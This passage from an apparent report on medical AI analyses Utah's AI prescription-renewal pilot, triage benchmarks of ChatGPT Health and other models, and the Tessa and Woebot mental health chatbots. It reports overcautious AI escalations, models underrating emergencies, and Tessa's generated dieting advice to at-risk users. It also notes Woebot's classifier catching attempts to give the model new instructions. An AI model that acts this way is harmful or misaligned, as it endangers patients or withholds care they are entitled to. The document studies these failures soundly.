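This second review covered only the cases in which the first physician had disagreed with the AI, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 86% of all renewals. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement, although some of the first reviewers' requests may have been unnecessary.

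Even the 91% is weak evidence that the renewals were safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians checking decisions the AI had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. In the metformin example, a physician reading the same interview could have approved the same mistaken renewal, which would have counted as agreement.

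The uncertainty also depends on the number of cases, which neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample included 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 84% to 95%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but gives no figures. It also reports that the state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address the concern about Doctronic's physicians reviewing their own company's system.

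### The cost of caution

If the same pattern held without advance review, the system's coverage would be 72%. The nine overcautious escalations per 100 requests take up physicians' time and delay renewals that patients could have had immediately. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of these requests.

Approving all nine would raise coverage to 81%, but the AI would have to distinguish them from the 19 that physicians wanted to see. Loosening the threshold for all requests would probably also let some of those 19 through. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and the office says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

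### What the absence of serious incidents can show

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

The status page does not give the number of renewals. If there had been 250, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious incidents at 1.2%. Completing phases one and two as originally planned, with 1,250 patients and no serious incident, would lower the limit to 0.24%.

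The rule also requires the cases to be independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back for a second or third prescription. Ten renewals for one healthy patient provide less evidence than one renewal each for ten patients.

A bigger limitation is that a physician approved every renewal in this period, so the clean record is little evidence of what would happen if the AI worked alone. Some harm would also take longer than three months to appear, or would look like the natural course of the disease. A patient whose kidneys slowly worsen on an unsuitable drug may never connect this with the renewal.

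### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they argued that a renewal is a clinical decision. A clinician who renews a drug has to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the treatment still works. The board warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

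Other medical groups objected. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued a day after the board's letter, pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI's interview covers the same matters a clinician would consider. The state also offered the board access to the pilot's data and a say in future proposals.

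Physician review is a good answer to the charge of immediate danger, but only in phase one. The board's clinical objection is strongest for the later phases, when the AI would send renewals before a physician had seen them. The state responds that the AI must first be shown to be safe in phase one. The strength of that response depends on how well the agreement rate measures safety.

The dispute continued into July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

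### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

The dispute then turned to what patient information the AI can access. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has received. A full health record can also contain blood pressure readings, laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, gives examples of what a dispensing record can miss. A patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or a hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

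The memorandum's main defence of the pilot is that ordinary renewals often lack this information too. Physicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see, and Utah's pharmacists can give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full record only from Doctronic would hold it to a higher standard than these services.

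The office concedes that the comparison has limits. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past measurements matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews.

The office considered three policies. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. This could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The loosest would change nothing. The office recommended the third, under which Doctronic encourages patients to share their record or book the appointment, and notes the reason if they decline both.

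It justified the softer rule partly by arguing that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This is only partly convincing, because the memorandum states that the list leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring but also describes laboratory results as relevant to metformin and statins, which are both on the list.

The office proposed extra rules for some listed drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also wanted to bar the AI from renewing short courses of steroids on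 its own.

These rules address the list's main weakness by making a renewal depend on the patient's condition as well as the drug's name. A missing blood test would stop the renewal. But the screening questions depend on honest and accurate answers. The proposal also does not name ticagrelor, another listed drug that can cause serious bleeding.

### One recommendation or several options

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that software offering a list of options could qualify, but software giving one specific recommendation could not. A single answer is easier for a doctor to accept without much thought than a list that requires a choice.

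The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. A tool that tells a doctor the only suitable drug for a patient can therefore avoid device review, but this doesn't extend to a tool that picks one of several suitable drugs and hides the rest.

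Doctronic's AI gives a single recommendation, to renew, and a physician reviews it in phase one. The revised guidance might help the company in that phase if renewal is the only appropriate option. The guidance fits the later phases poorly because the AI would send the renewal before any physician had reviewed the reasons. The software would then be making the decision, even if it offered more options.

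According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the pilot. That leaves the legal question open. The law professor Sara Gerke, discussing a newer Utah pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that Utah can waive only its own rules. She asks whether the newer pilot's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch.

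### Longer lists and new treatments

The Doctronic agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the state must decide on any extension. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add drugs, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. A closed list is easy to extend, and evidence from renewing blood pressure tablets would be of little use in judging whether renewing insulin is safe.

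Utah has already gone beyond renewals. The pilot Gerke discussed, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI system start acne treatment for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. The list of treatments is much narrower than Doctronic's, but the AI must also make the initial diagnosis.

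## Emergency triage answered with one of four letters

Utah's renewal system can pass uncertain cases to a physician. In a widely reported test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, had no way to defer a decision. Researchers required it to answer each case with one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency, even where it would normally have asked a question first. It rated the urgency of 52% of emergencies too low. Later experiments suggest that this figure depends heavily on the choice of cases and the required format, although requiring a letter sometimes improved the answers.

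### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran the main test for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* on 9–11 January 2026, days after ChatGPT Health launched. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and pulse. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care. The test produced 960 responses, one for each variant.

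The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. It had to explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter, and state its confidence as a percentage. The letters were:

- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** book a routine appointment within a few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- **D:** leave for the emergency department now

Three physicians on the research team set the correct level for each vignette from published guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. On the other half, ChatGPT Health did worst at the extremes. It underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies and overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. It was right on 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases.

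The stated confidence did not help identify errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and it did not predict accuracy after Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for differences between vignettes.

They also tested a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. Its wording was vetted and safe, but the software showed it in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, it appeared in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 that included normal laboratory results.

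### Four vignettes behind the headline

Only four vignettes had D as their single correct answer. Two described worsening asthma, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 were too low, all of them C.

| Vignette | Rated too low |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
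| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The headline rate depends heavily on which emergencies were tested. DKA alone would have given 16%. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Combining these with the original 64 responses lowers the rate to 17%. The 17% isn't the product's true rate either, because the test cases don't reflect the mix of emergencies that users bring to it.

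The 16 variants also add less evidence than 16 independent tests would. As the same reviewer pointed out, changing the patient's race, gender or circumstances had little effect on most results, so the responses to one vignette largely repeat the same test.

### Objections from a reviewer and from OpenAI

The reviewer had also suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring a single letter made the results reproducible and left less to interpretation. They acknowledged that a letter might not capture hedged advice with several contingencies, and that they had not tested other prompts.

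They argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound because real patients give less complete information than a vignette does. Their results give this little support. The chatbot missed DKA only when the message included test results, and across the four emergency vignettes it made slightly more errors with measurements than without, though the difference was not significant.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. According to Medical Economics, the company argues that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This is a fair objection to the test, but it is not evidence that the product handles emergencies well in conversation. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers plan to test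 updated versions. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the replication described next.

### An asthma case that failed only as a letter

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two studies in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version, from March 2026, they reported only the first study and attributed triage failure to the format rather than the models. In the October version, they added the second study and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage.

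In the first study, five models answered 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% under restrictions like those in the original test and 70.1% when the models replied freely to patient-style messages. The free-text condition also dropped the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so the format may not explain the whole difference.

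A narrower experiment kept the details of an asthma case the same and changed only the answer format. The correct advice was to seek emergency care.

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

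The three models that failed were using hidden reasoning, while the two Claude models had extended thinking turned off. A lack of room to reason therefore does not fit this pattern, although it explains many of the losses on mathematics and logic.

The failures seem to have come from the combination of the letter format and a particular way of presenting the case. When another part of the study presented the asthma case as a short patient message with a different system prompt, all five models chose the emergency letter every time.

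### The original vignettes in four formats

For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original vignettes, but only in the variant where no one played down the symptoms and the patient faced no barrier to care. They ran six models on the original prompt and on patient-style rewrites that kept all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two other AI runs converted the free-text answers to letters, and the figures below are averages across those two runs.

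| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Forced-letter answers did better than free text here, by a small margin with the original wording and by 5.7 points with patient-style wording. The last column is based on the same four vignettes, so it doesn't show that free text misses half of all emergencies.

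In the original data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 variants, close to the six models' 81.8%. It rated one of the four emergencies too low, and this 25% rate is a fairer comparison with the 16.7% than the headline 52%.

The format does not explain every error, though. In the asthma vignette with measurements, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard these as signs of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 variants, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Given the same prompt, the six models in the replication chose D in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log, so a weaker model may explain part of the difference.

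The asthma vignette without measurements is much weaker evidence. It omits the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings, but D is still the only answer counted as correct. The six models chose D in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and the physician who audited the replication did not agree that either asthma vignette had to be an emergency.

### Advice that depends on the next reading

On the four emergencies, every free-text answer that the graders rated too low was a C. For DKA without test results, the typical answer said that this looked like DKA and told the patient to check glucose and ketones (the acids that build up) immediately. It advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check them.

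This advice leads to different actions depending on the patient:

- A patient with reassuring readings sees a doctor today.
- A patient with high readings goes to the emergency department now.
- A patient without a meter or test strips also goes now.

No single letter can express this, and the scale has no level for "today", which falls between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". The researchers had told the graders to score the main recommendation and disregard contingencies, so same-day advice usually became C. When the models had to choose a letter themselves for the same patient message, they chose D in all 12 runs.

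A keyword count showed that 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. ChatGPT Health also gave conditional advice in the original study. In one explanation about DKA, it told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed, but only its letter answer, C, was scored.

The two studies can therefore both be right. Having to choose one letter makes a model round its advice to a fixed level of urgency, up or down depending on the case, the wording and the model. In the first study's asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in prose and then chose a letter for less urgent care. On the original DKA vignette, the same models recommended same-day care with conditions in prose and chose the letter for more urgent care.

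It is less clear whether the advice changed. Each format produced a new response, so the difference between formats mixes changes in what the model recommended with changes in how someone scored it. A cleaner test would have the model write its advice once and then choose a letter for that text.

### How graders turn prose into a letter

The two AI graders disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages, but they could disagree much more on a single case. When the models answered the original wording of the symptom-only DKA vignette in free text, one grader counted one of the six answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, while the other counted five.

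To check the two AI graders, a physician labelled 24 answers without seeing their verdicts. The sample deliberately included many difficult answers. The graders agreed with each other on only 13 of the 24. On the 23 answers that could be compared, the physician's label matched at least one grader 14 times and both graders only 4 times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then asked the physician what each of 15 disputed answers recommended and, separately, what the patient should have done. The physician agreed with both graders about what the answer recommended in 10 cases and with one of them in the other 5. But the physician's own view of what the patient should have done fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 cases. Most of the dispute was therefore about the right level of care, though some of it was about what the answers recommended.

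The physician considered 20 of 23 answers safe. This figure should not be read as an estimate of how safe the models are, because it reflects the judgment of one person, who also co-wrote the paper, on a small sample chosen for its difficulty.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among 50 clinicians who rated 112 psychiatric vignettes on a four-level scale. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agreed almost perfectly, but they used the same guidelines and rated mostly physical conditions.

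Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared answer formats, and their 15 chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they chose a letter and 96.2% when they wrote one sentence about what to do and how soon. Format may have mattered less here because one sentence leaves little room for conditions and because each message contained all the relevant facts. Even so, two people converting the sentences to levels agreed on only 82.6%.

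### What happens inside a model when it chooses the letter

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used an earlier set of the patient-style rewrites to study three small open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The effect of the format again depended on the model. Free text raised accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% for Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 81.7% to 71.7% for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell with free text, by 6.7 points, which could easily be chance.

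Gemma 4B's problem was partly the layout of the options. On 14 cases it was right only in free text, and in each of them it had chosen B when the correct letter was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy rose to 69.8%. The model was not simply attached to the letter B, since it mostly followed the content of the options when they moved. (In the first replication study, A stood for emergency care, the reverse of the original order, so the layout could have affected those results too.)

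The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for where the formats diverge. These tools break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which respond to recognisable subjects. The medical features they identified were active while the model read the case, whichever format followed, but inactive at the last position before the model wrote its letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most to the multiple-choice instructions dominated at that position.

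They also trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a case was an emergency. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.95 in both formats while the models read the case. Just before the models answered with a letter, it scored 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen.

The same classifier did about as badly just before a free-text answer, scoring 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so its results before a letter answer don't show that the letter format makes the model lose information about the patient. Qwen also chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases although the classifier was near chance, so the model must have used information that the classifier missed. Suppressing or strengthening features linked to the format in Gemma 4B changed at most 2 of 60 answers. The experiments suggest that the format has its effect when the model produces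 its answer, but the cause is still unknown.

Conditional answers were rare in these small models. Both graders identified four from Gemma 12B, two from Qwen and none from Gemma 4B, so conditional answers do not explain the differences in accuracy.

### A product that shows only the category

Clinicians at Penda saw a reason and a suggested action beside each colour, and they could examine the patient. A patient who sees only "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" gets no explanation and no examination. In the DKA example, reducing the answer to that category removes the instruction to check ketones and the warning about when to go to the hospital. The output is valid and may match the model's main recommendation, but the patient could wait overnight as the condition worsens.

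Returning to free text does not fully solve this, because a long answer can make the next step hard to find. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT's reply advised sitting down and drinking water, then listed many reasons to call an ambulance. The questions the user needed to answer came only at the end, and a dizzy person might not read that far.

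A developer could keep the clear category but add a same-day level to the scale. A line of vetted text under the category could explain when to go to the emergency department immediately. The system also needs an option to ask the patient for a missing fact before it gives a level.

Models may not use an option to ask for more information often enough. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on patient messages, some of which did not contain enough information to choose a level of care. When given a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models only asked for information in 33.5% of the cases where that was the right step, and often recommended care first. The instruction did not offer asking as a labelled choice. Adding that choice might improve the result, but a developer would have to test it.

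If the product must show a single level, someone has to decide which way to round. Rounding up protects patients who cannot check a reading, but it sends more people to hospital unnecessarily. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases more, and 97.1% of wrong answers were too urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in a similar order but set different cutoffs between levels. Adjusting each chatbot's levels afterwards improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, although the researchers checked this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

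A confidence score is unlikely to provide the missing warning, because the chatbots in that study reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they underrated.

### Testing triage in the form patients will see

A test must use the product's answer format. A free-text score is weak evidence of how well a product that shows only a category will perform, as is a forced-letter score for a chatbot that can ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing both formats on the same cases and reporting how often graders disagree and the direction of the errors.

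The rest of the prompt needs the same scrutiny. In a small extension, the researchers told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon someone had to see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, the highest result in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, although it had scored at least 80% in all four main formats. Each model answered each case only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Scoring software can also introduce errors. An early version misread answers that contained Markdown formatting, which made some models look too cautious.

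Testers should count distinct emergencies rather than responses, because 64 answers to four vignettes cover only two conditions. Graders should record what an answer recommended separately from whether they agree with it, since the physician audit showed how easily graders mix the two.

The studies by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not include a second turn, in which the model receives the patient's answer and responds again. They consider this the most important missing experiment. They propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that if the model's first reply requests a glucose reading, the model receives one and then has to give a decision. This would show whether a model whose first reply was "go now if your ketones are high" sends the patient to hospital when the high reading arrives.

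## Prewritten replies in two mental health chatbots

A chatbot built on vetted text only picks among replies that clinicians and writers have prepared, whereas the models in most of the triage tests had to choose a letter but wrote the explanation themselves. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, used only prewritten replies until the company running it added generated answers. Woebot, a chatbot for low mood and anxiety, used prewritten replies in its public app, and its makers compared them with generated ones in a trial.

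### How the software picks a reply

A conversation of this kind repeats four steps.

1. **Prompt.** The software shows a prewritten message, usually ending in a question.
2. **Sorting.** The user types an answer, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels it, for example as positive, negative or unsure. Some classifiers look for keywords, while others learn from labelled examples.
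3. **Reply.** The software shows the text that the writers attached to that label.
4. **Next step.** The script continues, or jumps to another part, such as a list of helplines.

The software can only show sentences that someone approved, so it can't show an invented diagnosis. But users can type anything, and each reply has to suit every message that receives its label.

A prewritten reply can fail to fit the user's message for two reasons. The classifier may pick the wrong label even though a suitable reply exists, or the writers may never have written a suitable reply. A better classifier fixes only the first problem. The second requires writing more replies or adding a fallback, such as a message saying that the chatbot has no answer.

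### Tessa's design and trial

Tessa delivered the Body Positive programme to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. An older version of the programme used human moderators, who improved the results but cost too much for large numbers of users. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues wrote an introduction and eight conversations to replace some of the moderators' support (*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, 2022). X2AI, a company now called Cass, supplied the software.

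The researchers then tested the scripted version in a trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, half of whom stayed on a waiting list. According to *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), worries about weight and shape fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the Tessa group than in the waiting-list group at both three and six months. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa at three months (95% CI 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six months (95% CI 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

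This is good evidence of a modest benefit from the whole programme. The comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether prewritten replies did better or worse than another kind of reply would have.

### Approved replies that did not fit

Chan and colleagues also read what people typed to Tessa. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 users sent 52,129 comments. Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month from December and brought the group any reply that looked wrong.

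Tessa asked users for a small healthy-eating goal. One answered "Don't eat", and Tessa's approved reply was to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". Tessa also asked users what made them feel good about themselves. One wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When a user said they had felt best about their body while underweight, Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence.

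None of these replies is harmful by itself. Each would have been kind after the answer its writers expected, but praise in response to "Don't eat" encouraged the behaviour the programme was meant to prevent.

In other cases, a suitable reply existed but the software failed to select it. Tessa asked users to post an unretouched photograph of themselves and treated the answer "No, sorry" as a yes. Another user planned to avoid negative talk about bodies because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then repeated itself until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and never returned.

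The team switched off keywords that had nothing to do with the programme, but kept the crisis module in case it caught a real emergency. The module went off nine times during the study. Chan and colleagues do not report how many of those were false alarms, or whether it missed anyone in crisis.

They also replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and wrote extra replies for negative answers. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for taking the time to think about the question. It no longer praised the plan to stop eating, but it didn't address it either. A reply that has to be acceptable after any message can't respond to much of what a particular user wrote. A Scientific American reporter who tried Woebot and a similar app, Wysa, found that both responded in much the same way whatever the concern.

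In the 26,305 lines of user comments after 10 March 2020, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. Their review can't establish an error rate, because they had no fixed standard for a bad reply and did not measure how often they agreed. Repairs also caused new faults. After the team added a reminder in January 2020, some users could no longer unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep reading transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished. The reviewers needed no more than 60 hours of reading over six months.

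Tessa also used some AI to judge the mood of a message, and Chan and colleagues call the chatbot a hybrid. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was therefore not truly rule-based, and cite the "great qualities" reply as evidence. That reply is a poor example for their argument, because it was Tessa's one standard reply to that prompt, and the team used the mood detection to repair it.

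### The upgrade that added generated answers

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website to visitors at risk of an eating disorder. The company Cass ran the software free of charge. Later that year, Cass added a feature that let Tessa answer questions with newly generated text.

The scripted version of Tessa usually replied to questions outside the programme by saying it had no answer. The new feature could generate an answer instead, so the upgrade weakened this escape option as well as the limit on wording.

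The first known complaint came in October 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, says that the text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, denies that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, somebody had added unsuitable text to the approved set, and a rule that permits only approved text does not protect against that.

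Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

In late May 2023, after news that NEDA was closing its helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. It suggested a weekly weight-loss target and recommended counting calories and weighing herself every day. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, received similar advice. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports Maxwell's statement that NEDA officials first posted on social media that her account was a lie, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving them.

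Doctors told the Wall Street Journal that the recommended rate of weight loss could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to read it. The approved praise for not eating failed for the same reason, although the generated answers went much further.

### Who agreed to the change

Cass and NEDA gave conflicting accounts of the upgrade. Rauws told Michigan Public that it was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson replied that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and Cass did not announce this one.

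Statements from the time support Thompson's claim that NEDA didn't know. In Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), she still described Tessa as a closed system that could not look for new content. In WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft said she had no idea how the advice had got in. When the Wall Street Journal first asked Rauws whether Tessa had generative features, he did not say.

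He confirmed it in a later article, The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). He added that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, including a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These limits on the upgraded Tessa were weaker than a fixed set of replies, because ordinary dieting advice can come from an authoritative source and still reaches the user when a disclaimer is attached.

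Cass later found unhealthy content in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend, Thompson told The Wall Street Journal in *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That rate of one in 1,000 is based on the company's own count, from a weekend when many people were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss. The article also reports that 5,200 people had used Tessa earlier without complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

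The trial of the scripted version provided no evidence about the upgraded one. Sharp and colleagues note more generally that results for a chatbot may not carry over when its software changes. NEDA was still relying on research into a product that Cass had since altered.

An organisation in NEDA's position could detect such a change with a simple program that compares each outgoing message with a file of the approved replies. In a purely scripted chatbot, every legitimate reply is in that file, apart from inserted details such as the user's name, so the program would flag the first generated sentence without anyone having to judge whether it was safe. The organisation would need its own copy of the approved text and access to the messages, so it would have to secure both in the contract.

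### The Woebot trial

Woebot guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. According to CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, 1.5 million people had used Woebot since 2017, and Woebot's writers revised its questions and answers in weekly meetings. In March 2024, Woebot Health, its maker, said that people wrote all the text in the live app.

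The company had already tried generated replies in an October 2023 trial with 160 adults, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 81 participants used a version with generative features and 79 used a rules-based one. They did not know which version they had.

Both versions asked users about their problem, restated it and asked whether the restatement was correct. The researchers counted how often users said yes.

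| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reflected correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of exchanges per user | 267 | 342 |

The rules-based version misidentified 80 problems and the generative version misidentified six. This is the best available measurement of how often a chatbot with prepared categories picks the wrong one, though it covers only one step of the conversation. Woebot limited the harm from these errors by asking for confirmation, so users could correct it before it sent them to an exercise. By contrast, in Tessa's worst exchanges the script praised the user and continued.

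Users were about equally satisfied with both versions, despite the large difference in accuracy. Woebot Health reports that most people in both groups believed they had the generative version. It also found no difference in symptoms between the groups, but the trial was too small to detect one reliably. Linda Michaels, a psychologist quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, objected that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a treatment works.

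### The checks around the generated replies

The generative version had restrictions too. A message had to pass through several layers before the user saw an answer.

1. **Crisis check.** A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others. If it found any, the message never reached the language model and Woebot offered a list of helplines.
2. **Topic check.** A second classifier caught gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to give the model new instructions. Woebot then steered the user back to the exercise.
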